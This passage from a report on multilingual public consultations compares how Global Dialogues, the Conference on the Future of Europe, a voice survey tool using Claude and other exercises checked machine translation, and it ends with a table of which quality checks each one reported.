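The organisers plan to release the data openly, which could make *Global Dialogues* easier to audit than the other exercises. If the release includes each statement in its original language and the translation that others saw, outside researchers could have bilingual readers check a sample. An English-only release would lose much of this advantage.

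When a consultation repeats the same questions in every round, a change in the pipeline can look like a change in opinion. Suppose the platform switches to a better translator between two rounds, and the share of Arabic speakers whose open answers count as "worried about AI" rises from 40% to 48%. Opinion may have shifted, or the old translator may have failed to convey some of the worry. An auditor could run a fixed parallel set through the pipeline in every round. If its results also changed, at least part of the rise would probably come from the pipeline. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem as long as their translations stay the same.

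This matters especially because the organisers expect others to build on the data, for instance by creating tests for AI models. A translation error could then affect how developers judge a model long after the consultation ends.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The European Union held a much larger exercise, the Conference on the Future of Europe, in 2021 and 2022. Its online platform accepted ideas in all 24 official EU languages and offered machine translations so that people could comment on and endorse each other's ideas. The conference is a useful comparison for translation, but not for later stages that depend on language models, because it ended before ChatGPT appeared.

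Counting endorsements wouldn't show whether the platform treated the languages equally. An idea in Maltese has far fewer native readers than one in German, so it would probably receive fewer endorsements even if every translation were perfect. A fairer comparison would count only endorsements from people who had read a translation. Even then, the counts may differ because Maltese and German participants proposed different things, so an auditor would also need bilingual readers to check the translations.

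### A voice survey with four tested languages

A smaller project offers a useful model for reporting. In a customer story published by Anthropic, the organisation PCV describes AIKKA, a smartphone tool that PCV's clients use to answer open-ended questions aloud in their native languages. Software transcribes the recordings, and Claude tags each answer for sentiment, emotion and theme. The technology supports many languages, but PCV's testing has confirmed its accuracy only in English, Spanish, Hindi and Punjabi.

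A customer story is advertising and weak evidence of accuracy. But unlike a claim to support "70 languages", naming the tested languages tells readers where there is some evidence for the results. If the health ministry had tested Spanish and Swahili but not yet Tagalog, it could also say so.

### The checks side by side

In the table, "not done" means the organisers acknowledge leaving out a check. "Not reported" means the exercise's main public description doesn't mention it. An appendix (such as the one to Anthropic's interview study), dataset or internal record could still describe the check. The peacebuilders' dialogue has two rows because its organisers reviewed the final statements much more carefully than the live ones.

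| Exercise | Parallel inputs | Back-translation | Review by speakers of the language | Errors by language | Pass mark set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacebuilders: live statements | Not reported | Not reported | Not done | Not reported | Not reported |
| Peacebuilders: final statements | Not reported | Not reported | Done in all three languages | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's interviews | Not reported | Not reported | Some hand validation; languages not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
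| Esch-sur-Alzette | Not reported | Not reported | Done by participants for each table's analysis; not reported for translations | Not reported | Not reported |
| Global Dialogues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
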